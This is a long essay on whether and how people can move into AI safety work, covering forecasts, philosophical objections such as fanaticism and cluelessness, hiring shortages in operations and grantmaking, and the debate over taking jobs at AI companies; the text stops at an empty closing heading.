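AI had almost reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel estimated how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

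Individual forecasters have also changed their dates. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, everyone it tracked who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting team AI Futures, also moved its dates slightly earlier. When the same people keep moving their dates back and forth, it is unwise to plan a life around any one date.

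None of these is a forecast of catastrophe. In the panel's survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A person can believe that and still fear a 5% chance of disaster.

The objection therefore leaves the size of the risk very uncertain. A tenfold lower risk makes the work worth roughly a tenth as much, which is still well above zero. Confidence that the risk is negligible looks harder to defend than it did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to hire more technical experts, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report AI failures, so someone who fully agrees with them would still find work to do. People without a technical background can do much of it.

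### Betting on a one-in-a-million chance

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger has forgotten his gun. He asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to come back with an enormous reward produced by magic. Pascal is almost certain he is lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives that the mugger is honest, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it. If the chance is one in a quadrillion, a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is worth 1,000 days in expectation, so someone who always maximises expected value should hand over the wallet.

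Most people think this reasoning is flawed, and some suspect that the case for working on AI risk has the same flaw, since it also involves giving up something certain for a small chance of affecting something huge.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any probability, however tiny, of a good outcome beats a modest certain benefit if the outcome is good enough. Hayden Wilkinson argues for it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). A simple version of one argument starts with an action certain to save one life. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred seems better still. Suppose we keep going, each time giving up a hundredth of the remaining probability and multiplying the number saved by ten. After 1,375 steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step was an improvement, and if "better than" carries along the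 chain, the final gamble is better than the certain rescue.

Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject one of the steps, which means saying that losing a hundredth of the probability outweighs saving ten times as many people. Otherwise they must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reach a similar result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, but they treat it as a real paradox because every way out looks bad.

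Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* examines other arguments from the same philosophers and finds that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. Other critics ignore probabilities below some threshold, which Bradley Monton puts at about one in two quadrillion. The mathematician Émile Borel called a probability of one in a million, roughly a Parisian's chance of dying in traffic on an ordinary day, negligible on the human scale.

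Borel's threshold, which would rule out our worker or nearly so, is a poor guide to decisions that affect many people. A one-in-a-million daily risk of death may be too small to keep one Parisian at home, but in a city of a million people it comes to about 365 deaths a year, and a council that ignored it would be negligent.

Voting raises the same problem. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American had on average a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, rising to about 1 in 10 million in a few states. Hardly anyone would call it fanatical to vote at those odds. The chance is small because millions of people share the decision, and together they are certain to decide it. Similarly, each worker in the AI example has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference because 1,000 workers share a one-in-a-thousand chance. Pascal's mugging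 is different, because the mugger's magic would remain unlikely however many people handed over their wallets.

Unlike voters, who know that the election will take place and their votes will be counted, people working on AI safety don't know whether the danger is real or whether their work reduces it. If they are wrong about either, all 1,000 of them may achieve nothing. Their one-in-a-million estimate is a guess, whereas Gelman and his colleagues could base theirs on polls.

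But if the argument counts only people alive today, a low enough probability does defeat it, because the most anyone can save is about 8 billion lives. In the earlier comparison with malaria charities, the AI worker falls behind the donor once the chance of making the difference drops below 1 in 100 million. Pascal can't use a low probability to refuse his mugger, because the mugger can always raise the offer. The argument for AI work becomes fanatical only when its supporters answer a low probability by raising the stakes. Bostrom has estimated that at least ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. If we count them all, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 10,000 lives, and a sceptic is right to be suspicious of a career that depends on that calculation.

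### Not knowing which actions help

Suppose a driver stops to let someone cross the road. The delay changes when a few people get home, which may change which children they conceive, and after some centuries the whole population may be different. One of the people born as a result could be a tyrant. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that our ignorance of such effects needn't trouble us. We have no more reason to think that stopping leads to a tyrant than that driving on does, so the possibilities cancel out.

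Greaves is more worried by cases of "complex cluelessness", where there are serious arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, a charity that saves children's lives may also affect the future size of the population, and there are arguments that this would be good and that it would be bad.

AI policy has many cases like it. Imagine a policy adviser who could help pass a law that lets only licensed companies build the most powerful models. If the main danger is a system that nobody can control, having fewer companies build one seems safer. But if the main danger is people using AI to seize power, the law might help them by putting the technology in fewer hands. It might also keep good models from people who use them to find and fix security holes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting access to AI could make a catastrophe more likely, though they admit that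 the open models they prefer could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

Suppose the adviser thinks the law has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction in risk is then only 0.2 in a million, a fifth of what it would be if the law were sure to help. If the adviser can't tell whether the chance that it helps is 60% or 40%, the expected effect could be a reduction of 0.2 in a million or an increase of the same size.

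Supporters of AI safety work can answer that every other choice has the same problem. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that, once we consider indirect effects, we may not be able to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to a charity that grants the wishes of sick children. If he is right, cluelessness is no reason to stay in one's present job. But we also can't claim that AI safety work does a hundred times more good, because we can't compare the options.

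It is more practical to look for work that both sides of the dispute would welcome. Reporting AI failures and protecting whistleblowers should help whether the danger is runaway systems or greedy companies. Even these measures could backfire, but there are fewer serious arguments that they would.

Much of the objection still stands, especially for work that operates through politics or competition between companies. It also applies to people in supporting roles. An accountant who makes a safety organisation 5% more productive also makes its mistakes 5% bigger, so the choice of organisation matters a great deal.

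### How much future there is to save

Longtermists often say that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, because so many people could live after us. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the first claim weakens the second. If every century is as dangerous as this one, humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this century, so reducing the risk now is less valuable than it seems.

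Suppose each century is worth the same and carries a 20% risk of extinction. If humanity is sure to survive the present century, it has an 80% chance of surviving the next, a 64% chance of surviving the one after that, and so on. The expected number of centuries, including this one, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/0.2 = 5.

Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point therefore gains a hundredth of five centuries, or 0.05. The gain grows quickly if later centuries are safer:

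| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if we survive this one | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.05 centuries |
| 1% | 100 | 1 century |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 centuries |

With a constant 20% risk, even removing all of this century's danger would gain only one century (0.2 × 5).

The usual reply is that the danger won't stay constant. Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley borrowed, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer if it survives. Well-behaved advanced AI might help by guarding against other threats. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time, and that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect this.

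But a longtermist doesn't need to be confident that risk will fall. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that later risk falls to 0.1% per century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected gain from the same one-point cut is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 1.05 centuries, which is about twenty times the gain if risk were certain to stay at 20%. Nearly all of that gain comes from the less likely scenario. A 10% chance is far larger than the mugger's one in a quadrillion, though it is as much a guess as anything else here.

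Thorstad's argument does much less to weaken the case based on people alive today. Cutting the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation, whatever happens in later centuries. Even the most pessimistic row of his table leaves a lot worth doing. His argument undermines the habit of multiplying by quadrillions of future people and treating everything else as negligible.

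### Too late, or too hard

Some people accept that the danger is enormous and conclude that there is no point in trying. The worked example excluded this view by assuming that 1,000 workers remove a fixed share of the risk, so the work always looked more valuable as the risk rose. That can't hold all the way to 100%, because nobody can reduce a risk that is certain to come true.

A more realistic assumption might be that the workers change the odds. At a 50% risk the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 1, and at 99% they are 99 to 1. If 1,000 extra people lower the odds by a hundredth of their previous value, the effect on the probability depends on where it started:

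| Risk before | Fall in the risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.09 percentage points |
| 99% | 0.01 percentage points |

On this assumption, people who think the outcome could go either way have the most reason to change careers, while firm optimists and firm pessimists have equally little. At 10%, the result is close to the 0.1 points in the worked example.

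However, the symmetry depends on the assumption being right. How much one person can help also depends on why the risk is high. Another researcher probably won't change much if alignment may be impossible, but if the risk is high because companies are racing and governments haven't stopped them, political work could still lower it a great deal. In that case, the high risk is an excellent reason to help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists, reasons somewhat like this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would take lawyers, diplomats and a great many voters.

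Clark also points out that small errors compound when AI systems train their successors. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate in each generation, it is about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This makes alignment harder than it looks today, and it makes work done before AI systems start training their successors more valuable.

Timing matters most to people who would need to retrain. Someone who starts a two-year degree in autumn 2027 will finish in 2029. Clark forecasts at least a 60% chance that AI systems will be able to build their own successors by then. The expert panel's forecast implies that the graduate would probably have decades of useful work ahead. Because the forecasts are so far apart, long training is a gamble on the later dates. An experienced manager who could start next month gives up much less if the earlier dates are right.

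## Which jobs other than research do AI safety organisations struggle to fill?

Experienced managers are also the people many AI safety organisations find hardest to hire. In 2025, 80,000 Hours and Benjamin Todd asked 38 leaders of organisations in the field about their hiring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, these leaders struggled to find people who would make great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The summary is a short newsletter that doesn't give the number of leaders behind each answer or explain how 80,000 Hours chose them.

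80,000 Hours' career guide *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer and director of operations. 80,000 Hours expects the shortage to get worse, because some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years and the organisations they fund will have to grow. It gives the example of a non-profit that plans to grow from about 40 to about 80 staff within a year.

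John Teichman of MATS Research, which pairs new researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, and he describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". Interviewees complained most about a lack of senior researchers to supervise junior ones, but Teichman also found growing demand for people MATS calls Amplifiers, who keep research projects moving, manage work shared by several organisations, and turn technical findings into something policymakers can use. When a reader asked, MATS had not formally checked whether the predictions in its previous report, from 2024, had come true.

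A 2026 analysis covers 3,654 AI safety and security jobs that 540 employers posted on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board tags each job with the main skills it requires, and many have two or three tags.

| Skill | Share of all 3,654 postings | Share of 349 leadership postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |
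| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52% |

"Leadership" here means any job with a word such as "chief", "head" or "director" in its title. The operations figures are somewhat too high, because until mid-2024 the board counted strategy as part of operations. Without strategy, operations might make up about 15% of all postings. The two columns still differ greatly. Employers looking for a leader usually want a manager, and they seldom list research among the main skills.

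Adverts show which roles employers want to fill, though, not how hard those roles are to fill. One organisation might fill a finance post in a week while another spends a year looking for a chief of staff, and each post counts as one advert. Employers also fill some senior posts without advertising them, and 80,000 Hours only lists jobs it thinks could do a lot of good.

Operations posts are among the hardest to fill, and heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026). It draws on what people in the field published about hiring over roughly three years and on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. Zurek found only anecdotes about founders and chief executives. A researcher may take over a leaderless organisation out of duty, which hides the vacancy from outsiders.

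Zurek, who had been in the field for four months, also warns that much of this evidence comes from a few organisations, especially MATS and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving helps fund MATS and is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones. They may still be right, since people who hire for a living should know which roles are hard to fill.

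Zurek has heard that many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people with the right experience could often earn more elsewhere. Organisations might reduce the shortage by paying more or by training some of the people who already apply.

### What these jobs involve

A chief operating officer helps decide what an organisation should do and then builds the systems for doing it, including those for hiring, pay and events. In a small team, they may also run the events themselves. Good systems let an organisation take on more people and money without becoming disorganised. 80,000 Hours cites a staff handbook, which works as well for a thousand questions as for ten. Zurek similarly says that filling the post of head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers.

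A chief of staff works for one leader, usually the chief executive. Some manage the leader's inbox and sit in on most of their meetings, while others take over part of the leader's job completely. One told 80,000 Hours that they had led an important hiring round and drafted the chief executive's public communications, which freed the chief executive to work on more urgent strategic questions. The value of this help depends on how the chief executive uses the extra time.

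Recruiting leads look for candidates, design trial tasks and manage hiring rounds. If they find someone better than the organisation would otherwise have hired, the benefit lasts as long as that person stays. They can also refer strong runners-up to other employers.

One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer people want the job. Programme managers design and run fellowships, workshops and other events, and decide beforehand what would count as success. They help other people achieve more by giving them training or contacts they would otherwise lack.

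Research managers help researchers plan projects, set goals and get unstuck, review papers, and handle logistics. They need to understand the research, but not as deeply as the people doing it, so a non-specialist with some scientific background might be able to do the job. The role addresses the shortage of supervisors that Teichman describes. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and many of them will need someone to guide their work.

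Nobody seems to have measured how much these people add. 80,000 Hours writes that a great operator can "multiply the output of an entire team", but its evidence comes from interviews with experts, some of whom hold the jobs in question. The effect would be hard to measure by comparing researchers' output before and after their organisation hired a chief operating officer, because organisations tend to make that hire when they are growing for other reasons, and good research is hard to count.

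The value of a chief operating officer depends heavily on how much more productive they make the researchers. Suppose an organisation has 20 researchers. A chief operating officer who makes each of them 10% more productive adds the equivalent of two researchers. At 2%, the gain is less than half a researcher, and hiring another researcher would have been better. The first competent person in the job may also add far more than a brilliant successor. For example, if each researcher loses a day a week to contracts and visa forms, someone who takes over those tasks adds the equivalent of four researchers.

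### Which posts outsiders can fill

People in the field distinguish "hard ops", such as finance and legal work, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes and staff. Organisations can usually hire people from any sector for hard ops, because payroll at an AI safety organisation is much like payroll elsewhere. For soft ops, they usually want applicants with AI safety context, meaning those who already know the field's arguments, organisations and priorities. Zurek suggests that small organisations want some context in almost every operations post, while larger ones have many posts that don't need it.

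There are few jobs for outsiders such as accountants. Only 43 of the 3,654 adverts listed finance skills, about 14 a year, and 27 of those also listed operations skills. Another 44 listed legal skills, but more than half of these also listed research skills.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers insist on context. The first is that it improves judgement. If a landlord offered a third off the rent in return for a ten-year lease, an ordinary charity might gladly accept, but a team that expects AI to transform the world within five years would want a chief operating officer who hesitates before signing. The second is that employers think people work better and more happily when they believe in the mission. The third is that context takes a long time to teach and busy staff are reluctant to teach it, though some organisations now run reading groups for new employees.

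Employers differ in how much context they require. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a detailed view of the future that affects all its work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, covers many subjects and has less of a house view. 80,000 Hours therefore advises applicants to read an organisation's website carefully.

Zurek thinks field-building needs the most context, because someone who decides whom to train has to know what skills the field will lack. Zurek also argues that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from organisers of effective altruism groups. A reader called this astounding. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has been organising people for more than a century and has about 4 million members, and the labour, civil rights and religious movements have their own experienced organisers.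 Zurek had already told another reader that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because few have "field-building" in their job title.

The critic has the stronger argument. Someone who has built up local branches of the Sierra Club knows how to recruit and keep volunteers, which is a large part of the job. They would still have to learn about AI safety, but the employer could teach them, and an employer that refuses to do so is choosing to limit itself to a small pool of candidates.

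### Experienced outsiders or committed juniors

Employers want people with both experience and commitment, but they say they mostly have to choose between the two. Zurek says the market offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means committed to the organisation's mission. Many employers choose the juniors. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says great junior operations staff can "eat their boss's job".

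Someone who has never seen an organisation grow from 30 people to 100 will probably make mistakes that an experienced manager would have anticipated. The experienced manager, however, may build an efficient system for the wrong purpose. Hiring for shared beliefs is also risky because people who agree with the founders about everything are less likely to tell them when they are wrong.

80,000 Hours gives differing accounts of how much experience people need. It concluded from its survey of 38 leaders that people don't need ten years of experience or a niche skill set to contribute. But its guide describes a top candidate as someone who has led operations while staff grew from a handful to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more. Both could be true of different posts. A junior programme manager may need little experience, but a recent graduate would be an odd choice to take charge of doubling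 an organisation's size.

### Communications

The evidence for the shortage Todd sees in communications is weaker. Employers asked for outreach skills in about 7% of the 3,654 adverts, and in 21% of the 440 from non-governmental organisations. But an employer who advertises for a writer may find one easily, and communications staff don't appear among the hardest hires in 80,000 Hours' survey.

Organisations also want communication skills in people they hire for other roles. Teichman's interviewees said policy work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. They expect AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years and make interpersonal skills more valuable. This may be too optimistic for communications workers, because AI can also draft press releases.

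### Grantmakers

The shortage of grantmakers is easier to quantify. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving whom Zurek cites, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety and together give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would handle an average of $5 million to $10 million a year. Hazell says grantmakers leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to investigate them. When people wish Coefficient Giving would do something, his former colleague Jake Mendel tells them it has probably not had the capacity to think about it much.

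Grantmakers are well placed to judge whether there is a shortage of grantmakers, but they are also describing their own profession. Still, their employers have hired as though the shortage were real. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team over the same period. In May 2026, Zurek predicted that a stock market listing by Anthropic would bring in more money than the field was ready to manage, and Anthropic listed in November.

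People disagree about how senior a grantmaker needs to be. 80,000 Hours has advised becoming an excellent generalist in a field first, perhaps by working up to management at an AI company. Probably Good, another careers organisation, also treats grantmaking as a later career step. Hazell, however, took his job at Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school, and Mendel says even junior grantmakers could help develop its strategy for technical work.

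The dispute is sharpest over policy grants, where critics complain that the people choosing between advocacy groups have hardly ever done advocacy. In reply, a grantmaker who also started young told Zurek that senior people usually have something more valuable to do. The grantmaker added that experienced outsiders often turn out badly, so it is safer to hire someone young who shares the funder's values and let them learn. The grantmaker also argued that advocacy experience teaches less than people think, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked.

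That reply about advocacy also weakens the case for letting young grantmakers learn on the job. If advocates can't tell what worked after years in a legislature, a grantmaker reading their reports will learn even less. An experienced advocate hired as a grantmaker would at least know how a bill gets through a committee. The case for hiring juniors looks stronger for technical grants, where Mendel's team has had to develop a strategy almost from scratch.

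### The dispute over jobs at AI companies

AI companies need recruiters, event managers and writers too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, which is probably more than the number of people working on AI safety worldwide. People who want to reduce AI risk disagree bitterly about whether to take these jobs.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) draws on three surveys of experts. It argues that work on safety research, information security or the rules for releasing models can reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall, while most other jobs mainly help the company succeed. It therefore recommends avoiding posts in business, marketing, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership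 enough to feel "awesome" about its being a force for good. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The case for joining is that someone will build very powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be among those who build it. A careful company at the frontier can study the most advanced systems, warn the public about what it finds, and set an example. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on how it would handle increasingly dangerous models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced them. On this view, even a salesperson at the most careful company does some good, because commercial success keeps that company at the frontier.

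The case against working for these companies is that they are building technology that might cause a catastrophe, and that anyone who helps them grow gives the rest of the world less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful, though not always decisive. Some people think a slower start would only lead to a faster and more dangerous rush later, when more computing power is available.

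Employees may also lend a company credibility. Some critics argue that safety-minded companies draw committed people and political attention away from regulation and into lobbying for the industry. They add that a company needs enormous investment to stay at the frontier, so its investors will push it to maximise profit whatever its founders intended.

80,000 Hours is unconvinced by another common defence of taking a job at an AI company, that someone else would do it anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so turning the offer down makes a difference, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. People who use counterfactual impact to argue that a safety job matters can't ignore it when they consider a job at an AI company.

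This argument became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

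*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's more specific charges, which are that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and has lobbied to weaken safety bills. The February change matters most to someone considering a job there, because it weakened a policy that was the best example of a careful company improving its rivals' behaviour.

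The signatories include safety researchers, defenders of open-source AI, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks agreement among people who disagree on almost everything else shows how serious the danger is. But people who disagree that much can't all have signed for the same reason. An accelerationist who signed out of distrust for a powerful company has not endorsed slowing AI development.

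Anthropic responds to such criticism by saying it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company aims to show it can "build AI carefully and succeed commercially". One outside observer, CA23 (2026), calls the strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, but grants that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. As CA23 understands it, the strategy is to reach the most capable AI that Anthropic can control and then pause to work on alignment while rivals catch up. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for the pause.

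The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had taken a middle position three weeks before the statement. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. He thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder. He also has a mixed view of Anthropic's lobbying. A leaked bill it drafted was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law.

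Nate Soares, who signed the statement, is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that force the choice. Applicants can test a company against this standard by looking at what it has done to get a binding agreement to slow down, as well as at what its leaders say.

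People who know these companies well have both joined and left them. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the summer of 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Fortune reported that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation drew much attention that September, said Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe no rival would be as responsible, and so are "locked in a race to get there first".

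Carlsmith and Benton both took jobs aimed directly at how AI systems behave. A recruiter or event manager at an AI company has less reason to expect influence. One more person in HR won't change much about how a company of 5,000 people develops AI, but a good recruiter who fills engineering posts faster will help it develop AI sooner. The skills that make METR's researchers more productive also speed up whatever an AI company is doing. A non-specialist should therefore take such a job only if they think the company's success makes the world safer, which is harder to believe without good evidence after the events of 2026. The case for an operations post inside a safety team is stronger, because the employee mostly speeds up safety work.

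## How hard is it to move into one of these jobs?

Operations and management posts in AI safety usually attract many applicants, yet they can stay open for months. One organisation told interviewers in 2026 that it had received 670 applications for one special projects role. Reading each application for five minutes would take 56 hours, and one interviewee said that a CV gets about 30 seconds.

A job can attract many applicants and still be hard to fill, because most applicants lack something that employers insist on. People who train newcomers to the field reported in April 2026 that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy often attracts five or fewer who are committed to the mission, know the field and are generally competent. They were announcing a new training programme, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. One hiring manager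 routinely sees at least 20 people per round who look ready for the next stage. Some of the difference between these figures must come from how much each employer expects applicants to know about AI safety.

One sceptic thinks the field has too many applicants and too little money, which lets employers make absurd demands. That explains the hundreds of applications, but it explains the long vacancies only if employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, as applicants report some would. A bad hire can badly damage a team of ten, but waiting does harm too. If an organisation expects AI to transform the world within five years, taking six months to fill a post uses up a tenth of that time.

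### Where applicants fail

Many applicants fail because they lack AI safety context. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions about events attended, programmes completed and the field's vocabulary. Someone in Berkeley can pick up this context over a few dinners, while a hospital finance director in Leeds may never have come across it. Employers can then mistake unfamiliarity for a lack of concern about AI risk.

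80,000 Hours says context on AI safety takes a long time to teach, but several people who run safety organisations think a competent senior professional can learn enough in weeks. One described a senior recruit who did so with no previous experience in the field and made the organisation much more efficient. If these leaders are right, some employers are rejecting candidates for lacking knowledge they could gain before starting the job.

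Personal connections help a great deal. In an earlier round of eight interviews, four participants said they most often hired people through someone they knew, and three of the other four implied it. AI has probably made it harder to get hired without connections, because employers can no longer trust a polished application. One recruiter has spoken to candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs.

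People from outside AI safety do sometimes get these jobs. The organisers of a panel called *AI Safety Needs Generalists* write that getting hired depends mostly on referrals and familiarity with the field. But one of their speakers, Joping Chai, worked at a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's Public Service Division before joining Apollo Research, where Chai now manages people and operations.

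Work tests, in which candidates do a sample of the job, ought to help people like Chai. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. But the tests can be long, and some measure the wrong skill. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a role managing a small team, including two tests that took eight hours in total. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, the unsuccessful candidates spend 1,996 hours between them.

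Location or citizenship also rules out some candidates. Some work trials require several days in person, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or can't take time off from their current job. Policy jobs often require living in Washington or Brussels, and some government jobs are open only to citizens or people with a security clearance.

Rejected applicants seldom learn which of these obstacles stopped them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* draws on rejection letters that one applicant collected from more than 20 organisations. Nearly all of them encouraged people to apply again, and almost half recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. Recommending BlueDot doesn't help someone who has already taken its courses. ML4Good, a training programme, does better. It has seven versions of its rejection letter for different kinds of applicant,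 including people who are overqualified or chose the wrong track.

### What career changers report

A 2026 interview study gives the fullest account of what the move is like for experienced people. It covered 18 professionals making a serious effort to enter AI safety, and 7 people who lead organisations or match candidates with jobs. Thirteen of the professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and operations, called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made.

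Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three had received a transition grant or a paid fellowship. Seven had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable, and five had started their own projects. Nine said they didn't know which signals employers were looking for, and one person complained of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand".

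The study is more useful for identifying what goes wrong than for estimating how often it does. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the researchers' previous article about problems with hiring, and people who had moved easily had less reason to respond. The researchers didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, so we can't calculate a drop-out rate from the seven who felt they couldn't continue. The researchers also had direct experience of the problem and were planning a remedy for it.

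A freelance web designer described a similar experience in June 2026. The designer had become worried about AI in late 2025, after watching a video about a scenario in which it goes badly wrong. They then redesigned web pages for two AI safety groups as a volunteer, took advice from two careers services, attended a conference and completed a short BlueDot course. After six months of "treating my paid work like a side project", they had promising leads but no paid contract. The designer also worried that organisations could exploit people who feel they must work for free to get noticed.

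Experience in another field can count against an applicant. Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former officials are too rigid for AI safety. The worker replied that public health staff constantly make decisions about new problems with too little information, which sounds like good preparation.

Some people move into AI safety through other jobs first. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes someone who ran a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, then worked in learning and evaluation in London and as an impact consultant before becoming an AI safety adviser. Those two intermediate jobs may have been easier for someone leaving a school to get than a job in AI safety.

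### The odds

The best available figures are for research fellowships, which many people use to enter the field. By one count, many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs a fellowship in research and policy, says programmes like its own accept 1% to 5%. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Of the 445 who selected the policy and strategy track, probably the most natural choice for a non-specialist, 17 (3.8%) received offers, though some of them may have got in through another track because applicants could choose several.

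A larger programme can be less selective. SPAR, a research training programme run by the non-profit Kairos, had 6,000 applications for its latest round (Kairos, 2026), up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least one in 12.

Far fewer programmes train people for non-research work than for research. An April 2026 count found about seven, with around 300 places a year in total, compared with more than 2,000 on research fellowships. The Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists in Berkeley, had 27 people in its first cohort.

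Nobody has a good figure for what proportion of would-be entrants end up with jobs. Some fellowships track their alumni, but those people have already got through one competitive selection. The odds for a single vacancy don't give the proportion either. If 670 people apply for one post, each has on average a 1-in-670 chance of getting it. But if the same 670 people apply for 20 posts and a different person gets each one, about 3% of them find work. To calculate the proportion, someone would have to follow a group of applicants for a year or two, including those who give up.

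### Help with the move

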